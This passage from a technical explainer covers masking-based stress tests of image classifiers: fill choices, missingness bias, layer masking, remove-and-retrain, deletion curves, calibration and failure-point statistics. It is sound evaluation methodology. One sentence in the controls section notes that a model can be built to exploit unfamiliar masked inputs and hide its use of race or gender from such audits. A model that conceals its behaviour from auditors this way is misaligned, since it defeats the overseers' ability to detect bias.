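| Grey, or the dataset mean | All content | Grey shapes, usually with weaker edges |
| One random colour | All content | A coloured shape that changes from run to run |
| Noise (a random colour for each pixel) | All content | A grainy texture |
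| Blur | Fine detail only | A soft, out-of-focus region |
| Average of the surrounding pixels | Most content, though nearby colours spread into the gap | A smooth patch |
| Generated background | The original pixels | Whatever the generator paints, possibly the same object again |

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) filled the masked pixels with the dataset mean, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel, and the results closely matched those for black. Blur distorted the classifier's answers less, but the researchers could still roughly make out a photograph's label after blurring the whole image. A classifier that keeps its answer under blur may therefore still be using the blurred region.

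Generated background looks the most natural, but it has a similar weakness. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that if a tester masks a dog's snout, the most likely completion is another snout. The classifier's output then stays the same because the generator has restored the feature that the tester removed. This risk is smaller when the tester masks a whole object and the generator fills the gap with only background, as in the browser tool that removed boats from a dock.

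Better-looking fills have not always given better results. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) trained a network to produce masks for a fixed classifier. They drew a box around each resulting saliency map and compared it with the box that people had drawn around the object. The error was 36.1% with no special fill, 36.2% with blur, and 39.4% and 39.6% with two learned generators. This tests whether a map lands on the object, not whether a failure point is right, and the generators date from 2020 or earlier.

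In video, the tester can also replace a missing frame with one from a moment earlier or later. *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* (2026) compares this with zeros, the mean of the available frames and pixel-by-pixel interpolation. Neighbouring frames kept the model's class probabilities and its internal representation of the video much closer to the original. That is an advantage if the goal is a natural-looking input, but in a stress test it may also mean that the masking didn't remove the evidence, since a neighbouring frame usually shows the same object.

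### Missingness bias

Missingness bias is a shift in a classifier's answers caused by the look of the mask, not by the loss of information. To measure it, Jain and colleagues divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them, either in random order, most salient first or least salient first. A patch is salient if a standard network's gradients are large there. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They painted the removed patches black for ResNet-50 and left them out of the input for ViT-S.

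By the time a quarter of each image was black, most of ResNet-50's predictions had little to do with the photograph, as measured by distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. With half of each image black, its predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were blacked out first. ViT-S's original predictions lasted far longer, and its wrong predictions were usually related to the correct class. On an image of a flatworm, ResNet-50 switched to a wrong class whichever patches were missing, while ViT-S either kept "flatworm" or switched to "sea slug".

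The choice of fill can seriously mislead debugging. LIME, for example, ranks the patches of an image by testing the model on masked copies, which need a fill. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight different colours and compared the top-scoring patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. The lists agreed barely more than random lists would. They then masked the top patches from four lists: ResNet-50's own, one from an identical network trained separately, one from ViT-S and a random one. ResNet-50's answers changed at about the same rate whichever list they used. A tester who had only ResNet-50's own list would have seen the answer change and taken that as proof that the patches mattered.

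Optimised masks have the same problem. Jain and colleagues adapted Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game to 16-pixel patches with a black fill, and on ResNet-50 the resulting masks did no better than random ones. Fong and Vedaldi's own experiments used other fills and finer masks, so this result doesn't directly apply to them.

The bias also appeared in four other convolutional networks, with irregular segments instead of squares, and with patches from 14 to 56 pixels wide, although it was weaker with the largest patches. Jain and colleagues also masked the people in 21,634 photographs from a second collection and checked which other objects each network still detected. The masking changed ResNet-50's list of other objects more than ViT-S's.

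#### Why a vision transformer can drop patches

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that describes the patch and its position. Its later layers update each token using all the others and accept any number of tokens, so a tester can delete the tokens for the masked patches after the model has added the position information. The remaining tokens still carry their original positions, and the masked patches need no fill values. A convolutional network does need fill values, because its filters multiply neighbouring pixels in a fixed grid and require a number at every position.

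Some of the difference between the two networks comes from their architecture. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for ViT-S too, it still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, though more than when they dropped the tokens. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows the same contrast in a handful of masked photographs. ResNet-50 assigns them to plausible but wrong classes, while transformers that drop the masked tokens classify them correctly. These examples don't measure how often this happens.

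Dropping tokens has limits. The mask can't be finer than a patch, so Jain and colleagues dropped every token that a mask touched, which removed slightly more than they intended. Each patch is either kept or dropped, so soft masks aren't possible. The remaining tokens also carry their positions, so the input still contains the shape of the gap, though not a fill colour.

### Layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi wanted a convolutional network to behave as if the masked region did not exist. Their method, layer masking, changes how the network runs and leaves its weights alone. At each layer the program does the following:

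1. Set everything under the mask to zero.
2. Give each masked cell next to the visible region the average of its visible neighbours. Repeat this outwards until the border is as wide as the layer's filter.
3. Apply the layer as usual.
4. Make a new mask for the output. An output cell counts as visible if the filter covered at least one visible input cell.

When the network averages each feature map into one number near the end, the program includes only the visible cells. The padding in step 2 prevents the false edge from the +1 and −1 example by continuing the visible colours smoothly past the border. Discarding every output that touches the mask would also avoid false edges, but the visible region would shrink at every layer and soon vanish.

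Balasubramanian and Feizi measured ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet while masking random patches, and averaged it over all amounts of masking, from no patches to all of them. The average was 18.1% when they filled the patches with black, 24.0% with grey and 57.7% with layer masking. With layer masking, accuracy stayed above 70% when half of the patches were masked. Much of the accuracy this network loses in a black-patch test is therefore due to the black fill rather than the missing image content.

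The order of masking gives further evidence that black patches do more than remove information. Accuracy fell faster when the patches were added in random order (to 18.1%) than when they covered the most salient parts first (to 34.0%). If lost information were the main cause, covering the most salient parts first should do more harm. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute the result to the shapes the patches form, since scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword, while the salient patches cluster into a blob. With layer masking, removing the most salient parts first did more harm than removing parts in random order, as expected.

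Most of layer masking's improvement over grey fill comes from the padding. Grey fill gave 44.0%, layer masking with plain zeros at the border gave 45.0%, and the full method gave 56.0%, averaged over several ways of cutting up the image and several masking orders.

The fill also changed which patches LIME ranked as most important. When Balasubramanian and Feizi ran LIME with black fill and then greyed out its top 20 patches, the classifier was still right on 70.1% of 512 photographs. When they ran LIME with layer masking instead, greying out the top 20 lowered accuracy to 33.4%, so the classifier depended much more on the patches found with layer masking.

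Layer masking isn't the best choice for every network. Some networks are trained on images partly covered with grey, so grey patches resemble their training data. A ResNet-50 trained this way averaged 72.3% accuracy under random masking with grey and 60.5% with layer masking. EfficientNet and MobileNet, two smaller networks trained with grey patches, were also more accurate with grey. A tester should find out how the network was trained before choosing the fill.

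### The outline of the mask

Even a perfectly neutral colour would leave the shape of the mask visible. If a tester masks a pair of sunglasses exactly along its outline, the hole is shaped like sunglasses, and a black fill makes it look a lot like them.

Balasubramanian and Feizi separated the effect of a mask's shape from that of its colour by breaking the mask. They measured accuracy with the object masked along its outline, then again after cutting the mask into four quarters of 112 by 112 pixels and moving each quarter to the opposite corner. The broken mask has the same area and colour, but its outline no longer resembles the object. It also uncovers parts of the object, so accuracy should rise. The size of the rise means little by itself, but it can be compared between fills. A small rise suggests that the unbroken outline was already helping the classifier.

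Layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with the object masked and the highest with the broken mask, so it leaked the least information. For classes like "sunglasses" and "obelisk", accuracy rose much less between those two conditions with black and grey fills, because the fill resembled the object in both shape and colour. A tester who masked the sunglasses in black and still got "sunglasses" might conclude that the classifier relied on the face around them. Fill colour can also make a tester underestimate the evidence in the visible part of an image. With a black fill over the bird, the network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse.

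A mask's shape can reveal the class of an image even when nobody drew the mask along an object's outline. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a classifier only on black-and-white masks of the pixels that various scoring methods had marked as important in CIFAR-10 photographs. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full images. Ordinary classifiers are not trained on masks, so this result shows how much the shapes can reveal about the class, but not how much a system under test will pick up.

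Rong and colleagues propose a fill that makes the mask harder to detect. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for the four that share a side and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, plus a little random noise. Where missing pixels are adjacent, the program solves for their values together. Rong and colleagues then trained a small network to spot the filled pixels. It made almost no mistakes when the fill was a constant colour, and far more with the new fill.

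The choice of fill affected which scoring methods looked good. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods twice, once by masking the most important pixels first and once by masking the least important first. A good method should do well in both tests. With a constant colour and no retraining, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.01). With the neighbour average, the correlation was 0.58.

### Remove and retrain

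Another way to handle unfamiliar masks is to train a network on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced remove-and-retrain, in which the tester masks the chosen pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network of the same design from scratch, and measures its accuracy on the masked test images. The fill is no longer unfamiliar to the network because every training image contained it.

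ResNet-50 scored 76.68% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. After Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, the original network scored 0.5%, while one retrained on images masked the same way scored 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the photographs, but a tester who saw only the original network's score on the masked images would have concluded that those pixels were nearly worthless.

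However, the retrained network is a different network, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the original bus classifier uses only the wheels, and the tester masks the wheels in every picture. The new network can learn to use the lettering instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the tester learns that the photographs contain a second cue, but not whether the original network used it. Because retraining measures what the data contain, it can still help a debugger find out whether a system could work without a suspicious cue. An auditor judging the existing system needs a test that doesn't change its weights.

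Hooker and colleagues argue that when accuracy falls after retraining, the masked pixels very likely mattered to the original network. Song, Cha and Seo give a reason to doubt this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). They masked half of each photograph in a dataset of 200 bird species and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when the masked pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one random rectangle of the same area. The rectangle may do more damage because it can hide the bird's whole head, while scattered masking leaves pixels visible all over the bird. Neither mask was based on any information about the original network.

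This lets a scoring method look better without improving. Song and colleagues blurred the maps of various methods before turning them into masks. Blurring makes the masks more compact, but it can't add information about the network because it uses none. After blurring, the retrained network's accuracy fell in 76 of 81 comparisons, which counts as a better score.

### What the 2026 experiments change

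Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the bias in medical classifiers. Their vision transformer correctly labelled a brain scan "tumour" when given either the full scan or a part that contained the tumour. When they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible, the label changed to "healthy". Across many scans, the errors tended towards "healthy", even when the researchers avoided masking the centre, where tumours are most likely. This consistent bias is worse than random error because a tester could mistake it for evidence that the masked tissue had supported the diagnosis.

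To measure the lean they use a formula that builds on Jain and colleagues' work:

bias = Σ_c *q_c* · log(*q_c* / *p_c*)

Here *p_c* is the share of ordinary images that the classifier assigns to class *c*, and *q_c* is the share after random masking. The bias is 0 if the shares don't change. If a classifier labels half of scans healthy before masking and 90% after, the bias is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

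The MCal correction leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only its class scores. It replaces the scores *z* with *Wz* + *b*, where the weights *W* and constants *b* come from a short training run on pairs of masked and unmasked images. The training pushes the corrected answer on the masked image towards the network's answer on the unmasked one. Using a separate correction for each amount of masking worked best. MCal reduced the bias from masking in image, text and table classifiers, and it often did better than retraining or than changing a transformer to ignore masked patches.

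This confirms that the bias exists but changes how we might treat it. Jain and colleagues looked for the solution in the architecture, while MCal suggests that much of the distortion is a systematic shift in the scores. Built-in handling of missing data can also add bias, as it sometimes did for a model tested on two tabular medical datasets.

MCal suits explanation tools better than stress tests because it is trained to reproduce the original answer even when the mask hides the tumour. Under heavy masking, when the scores carry little information, it can do no better than favour whichever answer was common in its training pairs. That could delay the failure point even though no evidence is left in the picture. A tester who uses MCal should report the failure point with and without the correction.

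The neighbour-average fill is still in use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applies it on ImageNet to guard against leakage through mask shape, and results varied very little across repeated runs with different noise. Song and colleagues report, in a 2026 workshop version of their paper, that the fill doesn't remove the advantage of compact masks. Blurring the maps improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons that used this fill.

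### Controls for the effect of the fill

A simple first check is to run the classifier on an image containing only the fill. If it labels solid black as "black grouse", a black mask is a poor way to test images of grouse. The tester can then mask random patches in a few hundred images and calculate the bias from the share of predictions each class receives. Even without that calculation, repeated labels like "maze" and "crossword puzzle" suggest that the classifier is responding to the mask.

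The tester should then repeat the masking run with several fills that fail in different ways, such as grey, noise and the neighbour average, and add dropped tokens or layer masking if the network allows it. Blur and generated background are weaker choices because agreement between them may only mean that both left the evidence in place. If the system fails at 30% masked with one fill and at 70% with another, the tester should report that range. An auditor should fix the list of fills in advance and has reason to keep it from the developer, since Sridhar and colleagues note that someone can exploit how unfamiliar masked inputs are to build a model that hides its use of race or gender from this kind of test.

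Random masks of equal area provide a baseline. Suppose that greying out the wheels of a bus lowers the confidence from 0.97 to 0.60. If greying out an equal area of road lowers it to 0.62, the test gives little evidence that the wheels matter. The random masks should also have the same shape as the real one, because Song and colleagues found a gap between scattered pixels and a rectangle (71% versus 28%). The tester can match the shape by moving the real mask to other places in the picture. Several positions are better than one, since any single position might cover a second cue.

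The simplest way to control for the outline is to replace a close-fitting mask with a plain rectangle. Balasubramanian and Feizi mention that the rectangle may cover a neighbouring object that should stay visible, and that it may itself suggest a class like "crate". Their broken mask avoids the familiar outline but uncovers part of the object. Another option is to use the outline of a different class, such as a dog-shaped mask large enough to cover the sunglasses. If the model still outputs "sunglasses" with the close-fitting mask but not with the dog-shaped one, the outline is probably the reason, provided that placing the same dog-shaped mask elsewhere in the picture doesn't change the output.

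## How the point of failure is measured

The failure point depends on the criterion for failure as well as on the search and the fill. A run can end when the label changes, when the confidence falls below a threshold τ, or when accuracy over a whole test set falls below a chosen level. An invented classifier shows how much the failure point can differ between these criteria. Image A is a photograph of a bus, and the last column counts correct answers on 100 bus photographs, including A.

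| Share masked | Confidence in "bus" on image A | Strongest other class on image A | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | "truck", 0.03 | 95 |
| 25% | 0.90 | "truck", 0.06 | 91 |
| 50% | 0.60 | "truck", 0.15 | 82 |
| 75% | 0.20 | "truck", 0.14 | 55 |
| 100% | 0.05 | "crate", 0.25 | 0 |

If the developer promised 90% accuracy, the classifier fails at about 28% masked. With τ = 0.5, it fails on image A at about 56%. The label on image A changes somewhere between 75% and 100%, because "bus" still slightly leads "truck" at 75%. The 28% and 56% figures assume that values change in a straight line between rows. For image A, the tester observed only that the confidence fell below 0.5 somewhere between 50% and 75%, so it makes sense to add finer steps there.

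Checking whether the label changes is most useful when another program receives only the label. A confidence threshold is more useful when the system acts only on answers above a certain confidence. Accuracy suits a claim about all bus photographs, but the tester needs the correct label for each one. The other two criteria compare the classifier's answer with its own earlier answer, so a classifier can pass by repeating a wrong answer.

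The measured point of failure depends on the level of accuracy required as well as the type of failure criterion. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (2020) looks for the smallest square piece of a picture that a convolutional network needs to recognise the picture's content. This minimum size grew as the researchers required higher accuracy.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A tester can also keep masking past the first failure until the whole image is covered, and plot the confidence at every step. *RISE* (2018), which introduced the ranking method of that name, defines two such curves. For a deletion curve, the tester masks the pixels from most to least important and plots the confidence in the original class. For an insertion curve, the tester starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order.

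Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, give single points from both curves. A network classified a photograph as "Pomeranian" with 100% confidence. Blurring the top 3.4% of the pixels lowered this to 4.8%, while a blurred image with only the top 2.3% restored scored 82.9%. For a photograph of a trailer truck, blurring the top 8.0% lowered the confidence from 99.7% to 14.3%, while a blurred image with only the top 3.1% restored scored 86.2%. In both pictures, a small region was nearly enough to produce the answer, and the rest of the image gave little support for it.

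The area under the curve reduces all the steps to one number. If *D*(*t*) is the confidence with a share *t* of the image masked, the area is

∫₀¹ *D*(*t*) d*t* ≈ Σ_j (*t_j* − *t_(j−1)*) · (*D*(*t_(j−1)*) + *D*(*t_j*)) / 2

The sum joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas beneath them. Suppose the tester also runs the invented classifier on image B, a photograph of a crate:

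| Share masked | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.25 |

For A the area is 0.25 · (0.925 + 0.75 + 0.40 + 0.125) = 0.55. For B it is 0.25 · (0.70 + 0.60 + 0.525 + 0.375), which is also 0.55. The areas are equal, but the failure points are far apart:

| Confidence falls to | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
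| 0.7 | 42% masked | 13% masked |
| 0.5 | 56% masked | 75% masked |
| Half its starting value | 58% masked | 88% masked |
| 0.2 | 75% masked | never |

A lasts longer than B at a threshold of 0.7, but B lasts longer at 0.5, so a tester who picked the threshold after seeing the curves could justify either ranking. B's confidence never falls to 0.2 because the classifier still gives "crate" a confidence of 0.25 when the input is only the plain fill. A threshold below 0.25 therefore gives no failure point. B's label also never changes.

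Only some of the other ways of summarising the curves solve the problem. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) measures only the area above a straight line from the first point to the last, which corrects for where a curve starts and ends. This gives 0.05 for both images. The largest vertical gap between the two curves does separate the images. It is 0.30, and occurs at 75% masked. *MCIR* (2026) uses this measure to compare a full and a lighter version of an explanation method. It requires both versions to use the same model, test cases, replacement rule, performance measure and masking schedule, because a difference in any of these could produce a gap on its own.

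Published areas may also cover different parts of the curve. Some researchers stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023). If the tester stops at 50%, A has an area of 0.42 and B has an area of 0.33, so they no longer tie.

#### What a small area means

Researchers devised these curves to grade rankings of pixels, and for that purpose a small deletion area is good because it means the ranking put the important pixels first. In a stress test of the classifier, a small area is bad because the classifier failed early. A classifier can therefore look robust because the tester ranked the pixels poorly. As with single masks, the tester needs a random comparison, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes a random order in its account of both curves.

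Some well-known methods do worse than a random order. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports four sets of insertion scores, where higher is better, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. A random order scored between 0.115 and 0.233, and RISE between 0.439 and 0.546. Occlusion, the sliding-square method, scored between 0.115 and 0.154 and did worse than random in three of the four sets.

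Deletion and insertion can also rank the methods differently. Both scores depend heavily on the first steps, when deletion is altering a nearly complete photograph and insertion a nearly blank one. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharply focused maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. It recommends deletion because the images stay closer to the original. For the same reason, deletion is a good way to measure the failure point of a working system, which normally starts with a whole picture and loses some of it. Insertion is more useful for finding a sufficient subset, as the restoring stages of the searches do.

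### When confidence is badly calibrated

If a classifier is calibrated, a confidence threshold of 0.8 means that 80% of the answers it gives at that confidence are correct. Many classifiers are not calibrated, and one that is calibrated on ordinary photographs may not be on masked ones.

Suppose a two-class classifier produces image A's confidences, and a second classifier always gives the same labels but with class scores half as far apart. Softmax turns the second classifier's scores into confidences of 0.81, 0.75, 0.55, 0.33 and 0.19. The first classifier's confidence falls below 0.8 when 33% of the image is masked, and the second's when about 5% is masked. Both classifiers change their label at the same level of masking, so the gap between 33% and 5% comes entirely from the scale of the scores.

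Good ordering doesn't prevent this. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions from text, treats calibration and ordering as separate properties. It measures ordering as

AUROC = P(*C*⁺ > *C*⁻) + ½ P(*C*⁺ = *C*⁻)

where *C*⁺ is the confidence of a randomly chosen correct answer and *C*⁻ that of a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means that every correct answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. Halving the distance between the two class scores changes every confidence but leaves this value the same.

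Instead of a fixed threshold, a tester can use a share of the starting confidence, like the δ of Kelly and Chockler, or match the threshold to known performance. Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026) did the latter in *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, which compared a video model with people. For each kind of action, they chose the threshold so that the share of the model's predictions above it equalled average human accuracy on the same clips. In their example, people were right 59% of the time, and the matching threshold was only 0.15. A tester who had used 0.5 for both people and the model would have counted most of the model's answers as failures before removing any of the input.

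### Curves that fall and recover

A model's confidence sometimes rises as its input shrinks. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues took smaller and smaller crops of short kitchen videos and compared the model's answer on each crop with its answer on the larger one. The answer changed from right to wrong 866 times and from wrong to right 257 times. For one video of someone putting something down, the model's confidence in the correct verb rose from 39% to 56% when the crop lost nearly all of the object but kept much of the surroundings.

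Still images show the same effect at a much smaller scale. In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) tested every square crop of a given size in 500 ImageNet photographs, then moved each crop by one pixel or made it two pixels smaller. Classifications changed from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong.

A search program can miss the first failure if the classifier later recovers. Suppose a classifier loses "bus" at 30% masked, regains it at 40% and loses it for good at 60%. A program that starts at the midpoint to save time gets "bus" at 50%, so it tests only heavier masking and reports failure at 60%. Testing every step finds the failure at 30%, and continuing past that point finds the recovery at 40%.

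The tester should report the first failure, any recoveries and the last failure. An auditor of a driving system needs to know the first failure, since an error with 30% of the input masked is dangerous even if the correct label would return with more masking. A recovery can be a clue for someone debugging the model, because the part masked just before it may have been misleading the model. The fill that replaced that part could also have brought the label back, so it's worth repeating the step with another fill.

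### Blur, noise and fog on a scale

Some damage affects the whole picture and has no share of masked pixels, so the tester needs another scale. For noise, the program adds a random number to each pixel, and the scale is the standard deviation of these numbers. For blur, it can be the width in pixels of the area over which the program averages. Fog mixes the scene with a pale colour:

*x'* = *t* · *x* + (1 − *t*) · *a*, with *t* = exp(−β*d*)

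Here *a* is the colour of the fog, β its density and *d* the distance to the object. With β = 0.02 per metre, about 37% of the light from a pedestrian 50 metres away gets through, but only 14% from one at 100 metres. A failure point for fog should therefore include the distance. The effect of blur similarly depends on the object's size in the image. Averaging over 10 pixels barely affects a bus that fills the frame but wipes out one that is 20 pixels wide.

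ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, made stepped severity scales common, but its five levels show only roughly where a model fails, for example between levels 3 and 4. The levels also have no common unit across corruption types, so level 3 fog may be easier or harder than level 3 blur.

A stress test can use the same types of damage in finer steps, expressed in physical units where possible. Because noise is random, the tester should repeat each level with several draws so that one unlucky pattern isn't mistaken for the start of the failure.

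### Changing a meaningful property by degrees

Masking a dog's fur shows whether a classifier depends on the fur, but not whether the fur's colour matters. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2026) change properties such as colour step by step with an image-editing model. The user describes the edit in words, such as "darker fur", and a setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly the model follows the instruction.

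Three classifiers learned to distinguish cats from dogs, one from ordinary photographs, one only from dark cats and light dogs, and one only from light cats and dark dogs. As the guidance scale increased from 1 to 15 on a photograph of a light-furred dog, the fur darkened and both biased classifiers changed their label. The classifier trained on ordinary photographs kept its label.

To measure the effect, Penzel and Denzler average the steepness of the confidence curve over all steps, ignoring whether it rises or falls:

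score = (1/*n*) Σ_x |slope of *F* at *x*|

where *F* is the classifier's output, *x* is the strength of the edit and *n* is the number of steps. A score of 0.01 means an average change of one percentage point per step. Ignoring the direction matters when an effect reverses. Penzel and Denzler imagine an age classifier that receives pictures of a young person whose hair goes from brown to grey to white. The predicted age may rise with grey hair and fall again with white, because some young people bleach their hair. A comparison of only the first and last pictures would miss the change.

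Random variation can also produce a high score, so they add a permutation test:

1. Calculate the score with the outputs in their true order.
2. Shuffle the outputs among the steps and calculate the score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times.
4. Call the effect significant if chance would produce such a result less than 1% of the time.

A smooth curve has an unusually low score compared with shuffled versions of itself. Image A's confidences change by a total of 0.90 from step to step in their true order, but by 2.85 in the order 0.95, 0.20, 0.90, 0.05, 0.60. The test also needs enough steps. Five values have only 120 possible orders, and each order has the same score as its reverse, so the smallest possible probability is 2/120, or 1.7%. A five-step scale like ImageNet-C's therefore can't pass at the 1% level.

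An effect can be significant without causing a failure. All three classifiers responded significantly to both fur colour and background. For fur colour, the ordinary classifier scored 0.0099 and the biased ones scored 0.0109 and 0.0110, so the score hardly distinguishes the classifier whose label stayed the same from the two whose labels changed. For background, the scores were between 0.00006 and 0.00060, and no label changed. To find a failure point, an auditor still has to find where the curve crosses the criterion.

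The guidance scale also doesn't measure colour. A setting of 6 doesn't make the fur twice as dark as a setting of 3, and the same setting may have a different effect on another photograph. A tester could measure the brightness of the fur in each edited picture and report the failure point as a brightness value. Checking the pictures for unwanted changes would also help, and Penzel and Denzler mention being able to do this as an advantage of making the edits visible.

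### From one image to a whole test set

Suppose a classifier fails at 10% masked on 20 of 100 images and at 70% on the other 80. The average failure point is 58%, although no image fails near that level. The median is 70%, which doesn't reflect the early failures. Defining failure as accuracy below 75% also gives 70%, because accuracy stays at 80% until the remaining images fail. A tester should therefore also report how many images have failed at each level, or the level by which the first 5% have failed, which is 10% in this example.

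Averages can also hide recoveries. One of Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues' measures, the average reduction rate, includes only the steps where performance falls. If performance falls by 0.1 twice and then rises by 0.3, the rate is 0.1, even though performance has improved overall. They chose this measure to study the size of the drops, and it works for that, but it can't replace the whole curve.

The average can even stay high while different images become the difficult ones. In *MAPS* (Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues, 2025), people viewed an image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had contained. With only the object visible, they were right 93% of the time, but their accuracy on each image had a correlation of only 0.38 with their accuracy on the original. With masks that kept the regions people had found most useful, accuracy was lower, at 83%, but the correlation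 was 0.56. A criterion of 50% would also be far too low for this task, because guessing between two choices already gives 50%.

#### How certain the failure point is

A failure point is an estimate, because another set of images or another draw of random masks would give a different one. Muzellec and colleagues calculated their 95% intervals for the correlations by bootstrapping, which a tester can also apply to failure points:

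1. From the *N* tested images, draw *N* at random, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the failure point for this new set.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the masks are random, the program should also redraw the masks for each image it picks. It should not treat all the masked copies as separate images, since 50 masks on one photograph of a bus provide little information about other buses. For the average failure point, the standard error is approximately

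√(*s*²_images / *N* + *s*²_masks / (*N* · *K*))

where *K* is the number of masking runs per image and the two *s* values are the spread between images and the spread between masks on one image. Suppose these are 20 and 10 percentage points. With 100 images and 50 runs each, the standard error is 2.0 points, so the 95% interval extends about 4 points either way. With 10 images and 500 runs each, the total work is the same, but the interval extends more than 12 points either way. After the first few masks per image, the tester gains much more from new images. A debugger studying a single photograph has the opposite need, because only more masks can narrow the estimate for that photograph.

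This takes many trials with people. Muzellec and colleagues used 50 random masks on each of 40 images, with 18 repetitions, for about 36,000 trials. A classifier could process the same 2,000 masked images in a single batch of runs, so anyone testing one has little excuse for leaving out the interval.

Images that never fail, such as image B at τ = 0.2, have no failure point, and counting them as 100% would be arbitrary. If more than half of the images fail, the tester can still report the median failure point, along with the number of images that never failed.

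### The smallest pictures people can recognise

The best-known experiment on failure points tested people first. In Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, the researchers started with ten greyscale pictures, each showing an object from a different class, and reduced them like this:

1. Show a patch to a group of people and ask what it shows.
2. If at least half of them recognise it, make five reduced versions: four crops, one towards each corner, and one copy of the whole patch at lower resolution.
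3. Show each version to new people, who haven't seen the larger patch.
4. Keep reducing every version that at least half of them recognise.
5. If none of the five versions reaches 50%, record the patch as a minimal recognizable configuration, or MIRC.

The criterion is therefore the accuracy of a group of observers on a single patch. Cropping also avoids the problem of the fill, because it removes the surroundings without leaving a grey area.

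More than 15,000 people took part, according to Ullman's teaching slides, *Minimal Images Class*. The search found an average of 16.9 MIRCs per class, which overlapped heavily. People could therefore recognise an object from many different small parts, but reducing any of those parts slightly made it hard to recognise. One reduction lowered recognition from 93% to 3%, another from 79% to 0%, and a third from 88% to 14%. On average, people's recognition rate fell by 0.71 between a MIRC and its unrecognisable version. For the computer models of the time, the average drop on the same patches was only 0.14, with a large spread of 0.24. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that those models lacked.

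#### Who chose the patches

The search affects this comparison because it guarantees a drop in human recognition. It selects patches that at least half of the human observers recognise but whose reduced versions fewer than half recognise. A model's recognition may not drop, because the model may have failed long before the patch became this small or may depend on another part of the picture.

Srivastava and colleagues looked for the models' own breaking points instead. They tested three networks and counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the top five. When crops were one fifth as wide as the photograph's shorter side, at least one way of trimming two pixels changed ResNet's answer at nearly 8% of positions. Every such trim changed it at 0.4% of positions. People hardly noticed the difference between these crops. Even when crops were 80% as wide as the shorter side, at least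 one trim changed the answer at almost 2% of positions, so the networks could fail abruptly while most of the picture was still visible.

In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) repeated Ullman's search with a network in place of the human observers. They used BagNet-33, which bases its answer on pieces of 33 by 33 pixels. At each step they kept the crop with the highest confidence in the correct class, until the confidence for every smaller crop fell below 0.5. At this last step, confidence dropped by 0.99 on average, and from 0.9999 to 0.0002 for a picture of glasses.

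| Patches chosen by | Drop for people | Drop for a model |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 (Ullman and colleagues) | 0.14 (Ullman and colleagues) |
| A network | small (Srivastava and colleagues) | 0.99 (Funke and colleagues) |

Both people and networks fail sharply at their own limits and much less sharply at each other's. This removes most of the support for the claim that only human recognition has a sharp limit. But the patches suggest that the two use different evidence, since a small change that stops a person from recognizing a patch often barely affects the model.

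The two large numbers also measure different things. The human value is a difference between shares of a group, so disagreement between individuals makes it smaller. The BagNet-33 value is a difference in the confidence of a single network, which can jump from nearly 1 to nearly 0. However, Funke and colleagues made their measure stricter in one respect by subtracting the result for the best of the reduced versions, while Ullman and colleagues used the worst.

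#### Newer models and video

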